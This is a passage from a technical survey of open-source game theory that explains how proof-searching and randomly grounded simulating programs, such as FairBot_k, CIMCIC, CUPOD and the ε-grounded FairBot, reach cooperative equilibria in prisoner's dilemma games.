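The last condition ensures that the limit leaves room for a proof. If f(k) were smaller than the number of digits in k, a system that writes numbers out in full could not state p(k) within the limit. S could then prove the premise for any p, including a false one such as "k is not equal to k". Critch and colleagues require only that f(k) eventually exceed some positive multiple of lg k. This is too weak as worded, because a very small multiple has the same problem. It is enough for f(k) to eventually exceed every fixed multiple of lg k.

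The proof of the theorem uses a second limit, g(k), that is much larger than lg k but much smaller than f(k). If f(k) is k, then g(k) can be a small fixed fraction of k. In the steps below, c is a constant, and c lg k is enough additional proof length to apply a general result to a particular k.

1. By self-reference, there is a statement X(k) that S proves equivalent to "if X(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". One proof of fixed length covers every k.
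2. Suppose that X(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) characters. Adding step 1 gives a proof of Prov(g(k), X(k)) → p(k), with at most g(k) + c lg k characters.
3. S can check the supposed proof of X(k). This gives a proof of Prov(g(k), X(k)), with at most e × g(k) characters.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give a proof of p(k) with at most (1 + e) × g(k) + c lg k characters. For large k this is less than f(k), so Prov(f(k), p(k)) holds.
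5. By the theorem's premise, p(k) holds.
6. Steps 2 to 5 show that if X(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k). This is what X(k) states, so S proves X(k) for all large k. Again, one proof of fixed length covers them all.
7. Applying that proof to a particular k gives a proof of X(k) whose length is a fixed amount plus c lg k. For large k this is less than g(k), so Prov(g(k), X(k)) holds.
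8. Steps 6 and 7 give p(k).

The limits grow with k, but the proof itself hardly does, so a large enough limit has room for it.

For two copies of FairBot_k, let p(k) be the statement that they cooperate, and let f(k) = k. The premise is then that they cooperate if there is a proof of at most k characters that they do. This is provable in S from the program's text, so the theorem implies that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate for every k above some threshold. They also form a program equilibrium. As long as S is sound, FairBot_k never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no player can get more than 2 by submitting a different program.

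FairBot_k is the first design discussed so far that always halts, forms an equilibrium with a copy of itself, and can cooperate with programs whose text it does not recognise.

The published proof of the theorem had a gap. Levine reports that an AI model found it in 2026 while checking a list of open problems, and that Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis that July. Levine refers to an "internal domination" requirement, which presumably means that S itself must be able to prove the length comparisons in steps 4 and 7, because the argument takes place inside S. A function can grow fast enough without S being able to prove that it does. When f(k) = k the comparisons are elementary, so the gap should not threaten cooperation between two copies. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) specifies a concrete proof system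 for these programs and checks its results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Levine credits this line of work with a verified version of Critch's theorem.

### Partners with different limits

Two players who write their programs separately will probably choose different limits, and FairBot_m and FairBot_n may then fail to cooperate even if both limits are large. Suppose m is a million and n is a patternless number with two million digits. The text of FairBot_n contains n, so it is longer than a million characters. FairBot_m cannot fit that text into a proof within its limit, so it defects, and so does FairBot_n.

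Critch's solution is to allow longer proofs about longer opponents. Let G be an increasing function and ℓ the length of the opponent's text. An agent A_k is G-fair if S proves, for every k and every opponent, that A_k cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters that the opponent cooperates with A_k.

FairBot with the limit k + G(ℓ) is G-fair by construction. CooperateBot is also G-fair, because the definition specifies only when an agent must cooperate, not when it must defect. A G-fair agent can therefore be exploitable. It can also search for proofs in a different order, or use a method other than proof search, as long as S can prove that it meets the condition.

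The robust cooperation theorem states that for any two G-fair agents A and B there is a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate whenever m and n are both above r, even if m and n differ. The proof of cooperation must include both m and n, so its length is a fixed amount plus multiples of lg m and lg n. A_m's limit easily covers the multiple of lg m, since m is much larger than lg m. The extra allowance G(ℓ) covers the multiple of lg n, because ℓ is the length of B_n's text, which contains n. G must therefore grow faster than any fixed multiple of ℓ, and ℓ² is enough if S can check proofs as efficiently as the theorem's third condition requires.

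The threshold r depends on the pair of agents. A player has to fix a limit before seeing the opponent's program, so the theorem does not guarantee that the limit will be large enough for that opponent. The length of the opponent's program does not determine whether the limit is large enough, because S may have only very long proofs that a short program is G-fair.

The mirror program can also cooperate with FairBot_k. It runs FairBot_k, which always halts, and copies the result. If there is a proof of at most k characters that the mirror program cooperates, then FairBot_k cooperates, and so the mirror program does too. This implication is the premise of the bounded theorem, so both cooperate for large k. Two mirror programs paired with each other run forever, but when one is paired with FairBot_k, the limit on FairBot_k's proof search is enough to make both halt.

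### How large the limit must be

The theorem shows that a threshold exists but does not give its value, which depends on the proof system, on how that system encodes proofs and programs, and on how the programs are written.

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, raised the possibility that the threshold is a "non-standard" number. Such numbers are larger than every ordinary number, and they occur in some structures that satisfy the axioms of PA. If the threshold were one of them, no program that anyone could run would have a large enough limit. This would be a serious problem if S proved only that some threshold exists. In the theorem, however, k₂ is an ordinary number that depends on the lengths of particular proofs and on the constants in steps 4 and 7. For every ordinary k above k₂, S proves that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate. That statement is about a finite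 computation, so S could prove it when it was false only if S were inconsistent.

Still, a finite threshold could be far too large for any computer. Levine lists finding an explicit one as an open problem. The general problem is to determine how long the shortest proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem can be, given a proof of its premise with k characters. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would give a proof length that is enough for cooperation, whereas the current argument shows only that one exists. Another part of the problem is whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of the agents' descriptions. As a first step, Levine suggests programming a bounded search in a weak proof system for two specific agents and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

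Cooperation need not take as long as checking every text would, because the proof of the bounded theorem works for any order in which the programs check them. Critch and colleagues note that if the first text is the proof that two copies cooperate, both programs finish in a tiny fraction of a second. They conjecture that two copies using the heuristics of existing proof software could cooperate on an ordinary computer. They pose this as an open problem, along with the question of how much the two programs could differ. A prepared proof works only with the partner it was written for, so there is a trade-off between speed and flexibility.

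A good search order does not help when there is no proof to find. Against DefectBot, FairBot_k must still check all of its roughly 100ᵏ texts before it defects. A practical version would have to stop searching sooner, and its author would have to show that the bounded argument still applies to the reduced search.

Levine says that Duclaux and colleagues have an automated pipeline that writes proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs. Such a proof shows what the programs would output, but it does not mean that the programs' own searches have been run to the end.

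### Proving an implication instead

Critch and colleagues also define a program called CIMCIC, which stands for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". It searches for a proof of at most k characters of the statement "if I cooperate with this opponent, then this opponent cooperates with me". It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Like FairBot_k, it always halts.

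Each such program will cooperate only if its cooperation ensures the other's. If the opponent is an exact copy, "I cooperate" and "my opponent cooperates" are the same statement about the same program and input. The implication then has the form "if s, then s", which any ordinary proof system can prove in a line or two. Two copies therefore cooperate as soon as k is large enough to allow that proof, without needing Löb's theorem. The proof's length can be found by counting characters, whereas the threshold for FairBot_k is unknown.

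CliqueBot also recognises its own copy, but CIMCIC can cooperate with other programs too, and for these it does need the bounded theorem. If two versions F and G have different texts, "if F cooperates, then G cooperates" is no longer true by its form alone. But suppose there is a proof of at most k/2 characters that both cooperate. Adding a fixed number of characters, c, turns it into a proof of the implication each program searches for. If k is at least 2c, the new proof fits within the limit, so both programs find one and cooperate. The premise of the bounded theorem thus holds with f(k) equal to k/2, rounded down, and mutual cooperation follows for large k. Critch and colleagues use the same argument to show that CIMCIC and FairBot_k cooperate with each other.

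CIMCIC is also unexploitable if S is sound. It cooperates only if S has proved that its cooperation implies the opponent's. Because S is sound, that implication is true, so whenever CIMCIC cooperates, the opponent does too.

A proof that CIMCIC defects would make it cooperate, because an implication is true when its first half is false. A sound system can't contain such a proof within the limit, since CIMCIC would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. CIMCIC's rule is close to Payor's, under which a program looks for a proof that if its own cooperation is *provable*, the opponent cooperates. With unlimited search in PA, both rules lead to the same actions as FairBot's.

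### Cooperating unless there is a proof of defection

Critch and colleagues define a program called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. (They call FairBot_k "DUPOC", for "defect unless proof of cooperation".) If S is sound, CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

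Two copies of CUPOD defect when k is large. If there is a proof of at most k characters that they defect, both find it and defect. This conditional satisfies the premise of the bounded theorem, with defection in place of cooperation, so they defect. When k is very small, no such proof fits within the limit, and they cooperate. Raising k therefore changes their outcome from cooperation to defection, the reverse of its effect on two copies of FairBot_k.

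The limit also determines how CUPOD plays against DefectBot. With a limit of ten characters, CUPOD can't even prove that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. Critch and colleagues are confident that a billion characters, about 200,000 pages by their estimate, would be more than enough for that proof.

Two copies of CUPOD are not an equilibrium for large k. Each gets 1, but a player who switched to CooperateBot would get 2, and a player who switched to a program whose defection has no short proof would get 3.

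FairBot_k appears to be such a program. Critch and colleagues conjectured that for large k it defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but they could not prove it. The two programs look like mirror images with C and D exchanged, but the symmetry is not exact because their proof checker does not exchange the two letters. The resemblance therefore suggests, but does not prove, that both searches succeed or both fail.

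Duclaux and colleagues resolve the match with what they call a transposition argument. Suppose the proof system treats C and D alike, so that swapping them throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. A proof that CUPOD cooperates with FairBot_k then becomes a proof that FairBot_k defects against CUPOD, and vice versa. If one program finds the proof it searches for, so does the other. But they cannot both succeed, because FairBot_k would then cooperate and CUPOD would defect, making both proofs false. Both searches must therefore fail, which gives the conjectured outcome.

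Critch and colleagues also consider CIMCIC's counterpart, DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Against its own copy, this statement becomes "if this program cooperates, this program defects", which amounts to "this program defects". That is not true by its form alone, but the bounded theorem shows that two copies defect for large k. The following table gives the outcomes of these matches when both programs have the same large k. The outcome in the last row is for a proof system that treats C and D alike.

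| First program | Second program | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot_k | FairBot_k | C, C |
| CIMCIC | CIMCIC | C, C |
| FairBot_k | CIMCIC | C, C |
| CUPOD | CUPOD | D, D |
| DIMCID | DIMCID | D, D |
| CUPOD | DIMCID | D, D |
| FairBot_k | CUPOD | D, C |

Critch and colleagues left two other pairings open, CUPOD against CIMCIC and FairBot_k against DIMCID. In both, one program cooperates by default and the other defects by default, so neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection is an obvious candidate for the bounded theorem. Duclaux and colleagues apply related techniques to further questions from this list. Where an outcome depends on an unsolved question about proof length, they state that dependence in their Lean theorem.

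### Bounded versions of the other modal agents

Barasz and colleagues' 2014 assurance covered all of their results. Critch's theorem confirms it for the central result, that two FairBots cooperate, but does not establish it for modal agents in general.

Critch and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was unclear whether existing results in logic were enough to establish bounded versions of all the modal agents, and they listed the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. With unlimited proof search, PrudentBot needs PA+1 because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. When proofs are limited to k characters, the corresponding claim is that no text of at most k characters proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA can prove this by checking each of the finitely many texts, so the difference between PA and PA+1 becomes partly a question of proof length.

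The same difficulty arises whenever one program's action depends on another program's search having failed. The proof found by a successful search is a short certificate of its success, but a failed search has no such certificate, and a complete record of it would be exponentially long. Critch and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game that adds a third action, encroachment, which pays 4 against a cooperator, who gets −2. If both players encroach, each gets 0. They ask for a program that cooperates if it can prove mutual cooperation, otherwise defects if it can prove mutual defection, and otherwise encroaches. Its second search matters only if the first has failed, and it isn't clear how the bounded theorem would apply.

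A general solution would be a version of provability logic that tracks the length of every proof, which Critch and colleagues pose as another open problem. With such a logic, the existing Haskell program for modal agents could report how large each agent's limit must be as well as what the agent does. Critch and colleagues think PrudentBot would be particularly interesting in a large population, where it might drive out CooperateBots and so make it harder for DefectBots to survive. But its second search takes extra computation, which the payoffs would have to account for.

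### Programs that are too opaque for proofs

FairBot_k needs a proof that its opponent will cooperate, but most large programs are too complicated for anyone to prove much about them, and companies and neural networks are even harder. If the opponent is what Critch and colleagues call "spaghetti code", FairBot_k will not find a proof even if the opponent would have cooperated. It then defects, and if the opponent defects in response, both get a payoff of 1.

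One reply is that players choose which programs they submit. FairBot_k rewards programs whose cooperation is easy to verify, so a player who expects to meet it has a reason to write a program that others can analyse. Critch and colleagues ask under what conditions a population that contains FairBot_k would evolve until every member rewards easily verified cooperation. This reply works best when the program is short and has a single purpose, and less well when the player needs a large system for other reasons and cannot separate out the part that plays the game.

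Another reply is that formal proof stands in for well-founded belief in general. Critch and colleagues identify three abilities that the bounded theorem requires of a reasoner: representing numbers and computable functions, deriving new beliefs from old ones, and representing those derivations and the resources they use. They expect very general reasoners to have these abilities, even those that don't write formal proofs. Critch had earlier suspected that the same effect could appear in neural networks designed for abstract reasoning, but acknowledged that this was much harder to make precise.

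They also describe how two institutions might reason this way. Each inspects the other's rules, culture and staff and finds that the other will cooperate once it is confident of cooperation in return. They then sign a joint prediction that both will cooperate, with the inspection records attached. The document is not a binding contract, but both sides can see that believing the prediction will make it true. By the same reasoning, two institutions that cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection may defect once they become transparent.

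The results extend to players that are uncertain of each other's actions. Critch and colleagues define a version of FairBot_k that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. For large k, two copies both find the proof, and each has an expected payoff of 1 + q with the standard payoffs. Neither player can gain by deviating. Cooperating more often would lower its own payoff, and cooperating less often would leave the other program without its proof, so the deviating player would get at most 1.

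This program still needs a proof about the probability, but a reasoner facing an opaque program has only a judgement that may be wrong. Levine suggests logical induction for forming such judgements. It assigns prices to unproved statements, as if they were shares, so that no efficient trader with bounded risk can make unlimited profits. This gives a bounded reasoner a degree of confidence while it looks for proofs. Logical induction is not yet a strategy for the game, and Demski's doubt about whether Löb's theorem has a good counterpart for uncertain beliefs applies here too.

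Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only a probability distribution over what the opponent's program might be. The game is the usual program game if the distribution is always certain and correct, and the ordinary prisoner's dilemma if it carries no information. In their experiments, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged in a model where more successful programs become more common.

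An equilibrium could tolerate some errors of judgment. Suppose a program cooperates whenever it judges its opponent trustworthy, which happens with probability r against its own copy and probability d against a program that always defects. With the standard payoffs, two copies expect 1 + r each, and a player who switches to the defector expects 1 + 2d. Switching therefore raises the player's expected payoff only if d is more than half of r. If r is 0.9, the program could wrongly trust such defectors 40% of the time, and switching would still lower the expected payoff from 1.9 to 1.8.

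The equilibrium depends on the highest value of d, however, because a deviating player can read the program and choose the defector it is most likely to accept. A sound proof system keeps d at zero for every defector. A judgement that is correct for 99% of ordinary programs may be wrong every time about a program designed to fool it, and one such program is enough to break the equilibrium.

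## Simulation that stops at random, with two players

A program that is too complicated to prove anything about can often still be run. The mirror program relies only on running its opponent, but it never finishes against its own copy. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixes this by giving the program a small chance of cooperating without running its opponent.

    GroundedFairBot(opponent_text):
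        with probability ε:
            output C
        otherwise:
            run the opponent's program on my_text
            output the result

This is the ε-grounded FairBot. The player chooses ε, for example 0.01, and writes it into the program. An ε of 0 would give the mirror program, and an ε of 1 would give CooperateBot. Cooper and colleagues point out that the program is easy to implement and can play against opponents that are hard to interpret.

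### Why two copies halt and cooperate

When two copies play each other, Row's program cooperates immediately with probability ε. Otherwise it runs Column's program, which cooperates immediately with probability ε or else runs Row's program, and so on. Each run in this chain has probability ε of being the last. The chance that the chain has more than n runs is therefore (1 − ε)ⁿ. This approaches zero as n grows, so the chain almost surely ends.

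To find the average length, add the probability that there is a first run, the probability that there is a second, and so on:

1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε.

The last run outputs C, and every earlier run copies the output of the run it started, so Row's program outputs C. Column's program starts its own chain of runs and outputs C for the same reason. Both players therefore cooperate with probability 1, however small ε is.

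If ε is 0.01, a chain has 100 runs on average, and half of all chains end within 69 runs. The chance of more than 1,000 runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000.

The two programs need not have the same text or the same ε. If one uses 0.01 and the other 0.1, the chain averages about 18 runs and still ends in cooperation. Only one ε has to be above zero, so the ε-grounded FairBot also halts and cooperates with the plain mirror program.

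### What a defector gains

Suppose Column switches to a program that defects with probability q when it receives the text of Row's program. Row's program gives Column's program the same text in the simulation, so the simulated program also defects with probability q. Row's program runs the simulation with probability 1 − ε, so it defects with probability (1 − ε)q.

With the standard payoffs, defecting always adds 1 to a player's own payoff and subtracts 2 from the other player's. Column therefore gains q from its own defections and loses 2(1 − ε)q from Row's. Column's expected payoff is

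2 + q − 2(1 − ε)q = 2 − (1 − 2ε)q.

If ε is at most ½, this is never more than 2, so two copies form a program equilibrium. If ε is above ½, Column does best by always defecting.

The calculation uses only q, so it covers every program Column submits that almost surely halts against Row's, whether that program compares texts, runs simulations or tosses coins. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* allows a rule that counts a program as defecting if it never halts, and under that rule such a program does exactly as well as DefectBot.

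DefectBot has q = 1 and gets 1 + 2ε, which is 1.02 if ε is 0.01. The ε-grounded FairBot gets 1 − ε against DefectBot, or 0.99, because it sometimes cooperates and gets nothing when it does, so it is not strictly unexploitable, unlike FairBot_k with a sound proof system.

The upper limit on ε depends on the payoffs. In the *Note*, the payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. A player then loses 3 instead of 2 when the other defects, so the condition becomes 3(1 − ε) ≥ 1, and ε can be as high as 2/3.

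### Why a random depth works when a known depth fails

Mₙ, the fixed-depth mirror program, can be exploited because its opponent receives the text of Mₙ₋₁ in the simulation and that of Mₙ in the real game. The ε-grounded FairBot has no lower-level version, so its opponent receives the same text in both and cannot tell the simulation from the real game. Cooper and colleagues make this point about their generalisation of the program, and compare the situation to a repeated game in which the players never know whether the current round is the last.

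Xₘ scored 3 against a fixed-depth program by putting a defector at the bottom of its chain and matching the other program's depth. A player can try a similar deviation against the ε-grounded FairBot with a program that defects with probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent. The chain then ends in cooperation if FairBot stops it and in defection if the deviating program does. FairBot cooperates with probability 1/(2 − ε), and the deviating program cooperates with probability (1 − ε)/(2 − ε). If ε is 0.01, both probabilities are close to ½, and the deviating player expects about 1.51. The player can't improve on this by adjusting the program's depth, because FairBot has no fixed depth to match.

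The argument assumes that a program can observe only the text it receives. On a real computer, it might be able to read the clock or count how many programs are waiting for it to finish. It could then cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game, so whoever runs the game would have to hide this information.

### A fresh coin for every run

Each run must also make its own random choice. The appendix to the *Note* models randomness by giving a deterministic program an endless string of random bits. If ε is 1/2ⁿ, the program cooperates immediately when the first n bits are all zero. For example, if n = 2, then ε is ¼ and the program cooperates immediately when the string begins with 00.

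Suppose the string begins 10 01 11 00. The first run reads 10 and starts a simulation. If it removes those two bits and passes on the rest, the second run reads 01, the third reads 11, and the fourth reads 00 and cooperates. If it passes on the whole string instead, every later run also reads 10. Two copies that reuse the string therefore cooperate immediately with probability ε and otherwise run forever.

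Before starting a simulation, Cooper and colleagues' programs discard the random numbers they have already used. An ordinary implementation could easily get this wrong by starting the random number generator from the same seed in every run.

The simulation uses fresh coin flips, so it only samples the opponent's behaviour. Against an opponent that cooperates half the time, the ε-grounded FairBot may cooperate because the opponent did so in the simulation, only for the opponent to defect in the real game. This doesn't affect the equilibrium calculation, which depends only on how often each player defects.

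### Is halting with probability 1 enough?

The ε-grounded FairBot has no guaranteed upper limit on the number of runs, so anyone who requires one cannot use it. A player can make a long delay as unlikely as they want by choosing a larger ε, but this also raises a defector's expected payoff.

| ε | Average runs in a chain | Length that at most one chain in a million exceeds | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
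| 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 132 | 1.20 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,375 | 1.02 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 13,809 | 1.002 |

Most computers limit the number of nested calls anyway. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives a short Python version of the program, and Python by default raises an error at about 1,000 nested calls. With ε = 0.01, two copies would reach a limit of 1,000 runs in about 4 of every 100,000 chains, so the program needs a default action for those cases.

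Defaulting to cooperation breaks the equilibrium, because the time-wasting defector would again earn 3. If the default is defection, each copy defects with a small probability δ, and each player's expected payoff is 2 − δ. Switching to CooperateBot would raise this to 2, and no other program would do better as long as ε is at most ½. The capped version is therefore not quite an equilibrium, but no player can gain more than δ by switching, which is about 0.00004 here. With the mirror program and a fixed step budget, a player could gain 1 by switching, because two copies always exhausted their budgets.

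The post's example of a hard limit is BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for one second and defects if it has no answer by then. According to the post, BudgetBot can time out against the ε-grounded FairBot. How often this happens depends on ε and the computer's speed. When ε is 0.01, the match takes about 200 short runs on average, which an ordinary computer can finish in well under a second. If ε were one in a billion, BudgetBot would almost always time out.

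A reply to the post suggests giving each program a computation allowance, part of which it can pass on to the programs it simulates. This would guarantee that the simulations end, but a program that could read its remaining allowance might be able to tell whether it was being simulated. It could then exploit its opponent as it could exploit Mₙ.

### Strategies for repeated games as programs

The ε-grounded FairBot resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld extends the comparison to other two-player games. The general program, the ε-grounded πBot, has an opening action and a policy π that specifies its response to each of the opponent's actions.

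    GroundedPiBot(opponent_text):
        with probability ε:
            output the opening action
        otherwise:
            run the opponent's program on my_text to get an action a
            output π(a)

For the ε-grounded FairBot, the opening action is C and π(a) is simply a.

When two of these programs meet, the last run in the chain corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, because it has no earlier move to respond to. The run that started it corresponds to the second round, and so on back to the real run, which corresponds to the final round. The number of rounds is random, as in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. But the players receive payoffs only for the real game, and each program works out its move with a separate chain.

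When tit for tat plays against a player who always defects, the defector gets 3 and tit for tat gets 0 in the first round, and both get 1 in every later round. The first round is also the last with probability ε, so the expected payoffs in the last round are 1 + 2ε for the defector and 1 − ε for tit for tat. DefectBot and the ε-grounded FairBot get these same payoffs, respectively, in the program game.

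Oesterheld proves that the programs inherit properties of the underlying strategies. One is exploitability, which Oesterheld described to Filan as how much more an opponent can get than the player who uses the strategy. Against an opponent that defects with probability q, the ε-grounded FairBot gets 3εq less than the opponent, so the difference is at most 3ε, or 0.03 if ε is 0.01.

Other policies suit games with degrees of cooperation. Oesterheld mentioned one that responds slightly more cooperatively than the opponent. Suppose each player can contribute between 0 and 10 units to a joint project. A program could open with 0 and answer any contribution with one unit more, up to the maximum. Two such programs contribute 10 each only if both go through at least 11 runs. If ε is 0.01, each has about a 90% chance of doing so. However, an opponent could exploit this policy by always contributing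 9, since the program would usually respond with 10.

Responding only to the opponent's last move is quite restrictive. Grim trigger, which defects forever after the opponent's first defection, requires the full history. Win-stay, lose-switch repeats the player's last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected, so it also requires the player's own last move. Getting this extra information would take more simulations, and new simulations could then start faster than existing chains end, as also happens with three or more players.

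Cooper and colleagues note that, even in two-player games, these programs can't enforce every equilibrium allowed by Tennenholtz's folk theorem. For example, the players might agree that Row always cooperates and Column cooperates 60% of the time. If Row's program simulates Column's and gets D, that could be either an agreed defection or a deviation. Row's program must therefore cooperate whether it gets C or D to keep the agreement, so Column can switch to DefectBot and get a payoff of 3.

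### Hundreds of runs for an obvious answer

Two ε-grounded FairBots may run each other hundreds of times to produce an answer that a person could get by reading the code. Filan called this wasteful, since the time needed to find a proof of cooperation does not depend on ε. Oesterheld largely agreed, especially if ε is very small. However, this comparison favors proof search because it assumes that the program finds the right proof quickly. A literal FairBot_k may have to check an enormous number of candidate proofs first.

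Oesterheld suggested handling the problem as compilers do, by recognising a few common patterns and replacing them with faster code. For two grounded programs, the computer could pick the length of the chain at random in one step, using the right probabilities, then take the opening action of the last program in the chain and apply the two response policies in turn. With two ε-grounded FairBots, the opening action is C and copying it any number of times still gives C, so the computer could skip even the random choice. This takes some analysis of the programs, but not a general search for proofs.

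Filan's own suggestion was to compare source texts first, cooperate immediately if they match, and simulate only if they differ. An extra space in one program would make the comparison fail, as it does for CliqueBot, but here the programs would only take longer, because they would still cooperate after simulating each other.

The problem also matters less if ε is larger. At 0.4, a chain averages 2.5 runs, and DefectBot still gets only 1.8.

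### Cooperating with CooperateBot

The ε-grounded FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, although it could get 3 by defecting. Filan thought this was a pity. Oesterheld replied that it depends on where the opponent came from. There is no strategic reason to cooperate with a rock with "cooperate" written on it, but a person who understands program games may have submitted CooperateBot as part of a plan.

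In Oesterheld's example, the other player chooses at random from the fixed-depth programs M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on. M₀ is CooperateBot, and each later program cooperates if its opponent cooperates with the program before it.

Suppose the player submits Mₙ with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ. An opponent that defects against Mₙ gains 1 when the player has submitted Mₙ. But Mₙ₊₁ simulates this match and copies the defection, so the opponent loses 2 when the player has submitted Mₙ₊₁. The second case is 1 − ε times as likely as the first, so defecting benefits the opponent only if 1 > 2(1 − ε), which means ε > ½. For any smaller ε, the best response is to cooperate with every program in the hierarchy, including CooperateBot.

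The condition is the same as for the ε-grounded FairBot because the player chooses the depth at random in the same way, but before the game instead of during it. Two players who both do this are also in equilibrium. Any two programs they submit are certain to halt after a limited number of simulations, which is the stronger kind of halting that the ε-grounded FairBot lacks. This method works only if neither player learns which program the other has drawn before submitting their own.

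Filan was not fully persuaded, since most things are not agents and people submit badly written programs to tournaments. Oesterheld agreed that in a tournament it would mostly make sense to exploit such programs, and guessed that perhaps 30% of entries would do nothing useful. Tit for tat also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, but a player in a repeated game can defect once, perhaps in round 20, to see how the opponent responds. A program in a one-shot game has no later round in which to use what it learns.

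A program could check whether its opponent's code ever uses the text it receives, and defect if it doesn't. This catches the simplest versions of CooperateBot, but Oesterheld regarded such checks as tricks. The program could instead borrow PrudentBot's test. If it doesn't cooperate immediately, it first simulates the opponent against DefectBot, and defects if the opponent cooperates.

This version does poorly against its own copy. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so each test has an ε chance of rejecting a copy by mistake. The chain averages roughly 1/ε runs if nothing goes wrong, which leaves many opportunities for a mistake. As a result, each copy cooperates with probability only 1/(2 − ε), just over half. The program can instead run the test twice and reject only opponents that cooperate both times. If ε is 0.01, this raises the probability of cooperation between copies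 to about 99%.

An opponent can easily evade even the repeated test, because it can read the source code of the program it is playing against. A program that defects against DefectBot and cooperates with everything else would pass, although one could safely defect against it. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* finds the same weakness in a test that simulates the opponent against CooperateBot.

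Filan wanted the program to find out whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program itself defected. Simulating the opponent against DefectBot doesn't answer this, because DefectBot is a different program. Oesterheld suggested that the question would be clearer in a game where programs can run each other but not read each other's code. One could then replace every call to the program with a fixed action and see how the opponent responds.

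### Playing against programs that search for proofs

The *Note* shows that the ε-grounded FairBot and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. Let A be the statement that the proof-based FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates however its coin lands. The argument takes four steps.

1. PA proves □B → A, because the proof-based FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent does.
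2. PA proves A → B, because the ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates immediately or copies its opponent.
3. PA therefore proves □B → B.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

The proof-based FairBot finds the proof of B and cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates too. PA needs no special theory of probability for this, because a proof can treat the random bits as an input and cover both the case where they make the program cooperate immediately and the case where they make it simulate.

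CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. It doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because step 2, with CIMCIC in place of the proof-based FairBot, is the statement it tries to prove.

FairBot_k can replace the unlimited version if the limit k is large enough, by the same kind of argument as for the mirror program. The match is then certain to halt, although the ε-grounded FairBot's single simulation may take a very long time.

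PrudentBot needs a small change because the original cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. The *Note* therefore has PrudentBot require a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, both programs cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability ε. (The proposition as worded also gives defection when θ equals 1 − ε, but its proof and PrudentBot's definition both give cooperation.) A player who submits PrudentBot must choose θ without knowing the other player's ε. Setting θ to 0.9 would allow for any ε up to 0.1.

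Any two of these four designs (the proof-based FairBot, CIMCIC, the adjusted PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot) cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium if ε and θ are within their limits. CliqueBot is not compatible with any of them, because it defects against every program whose text differs from its own.

However, if the ε-grounded FairBot is part of a much larger program that is too complicated to analyse, FairBot_k defects, and the ε-grounded FairBot usually copies that defection. Two ε-grounded FairBots inside such programs would still cooperate, because neither has to prove anything about the other.

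## Simulation with three or more players

With two players, each run of an ε-grounded program starts at most one other run, so the runs form a chain that almost surely ends. The natural extension to three players is a program that cooperates immediately with probability ε, and otherwise runs both of the other programs and cooperates only if they both do. But each of those runs may start two more, so the runs form a tree in which new branches can start faster than existing ones end.

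### Runs that multiply

Suppose all three players submit this program, and let x be the probability that a run halts. The run cooperates immediately with probability ε. Otherwise it halts only if both of the runs it starts halt, which has probability x² because they make separate random choices. Therefore

x = ε + (1 − ε)x².

The equation has two solutions, x = 1 and x = ε/(1 − ε). We can find the right one by working out how likely a run is to finish within a given depth. If ε is 0.1, a run has probability 0.1 of finishing without starting any others. It has probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.109 of finishing with at most one level of runs below it, and about 0.1107 with at most two. These probabilities rise towards 1/9 but never pass it, so a run halts with probability 1/9, and all three players get an answer in only about one game in 700.

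The halting probability is ε/(1 − ε) when ε is below ½. A smaller ε therefore makes the programs less likely to halt, whereas in the two-player game it only made the chain longer.

Cooper and colleagues prove that if each run directly starts more than one simulation on average, the programs have a positive probability of never halting. If the average is exactly one, the expected running time is infinite even when the programs almost surely halt. With n players, a program that simulates all the others starts (n − 1)(1 − ε) simulations on average. To keep this at or below one, ε must be at least 1/2 with three players, 2/3 with four and 8/9 with ten. A program that ignores the other players that often can do little to deter them from defecting.

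### Simulating one player at random

In some games, a program can avoid the problem by simulating just one of the other players. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff, including their own, and each defector keeps 2. Each player gets 3 if all cooperate and 2 if all defect, while a lone defector gets 4.

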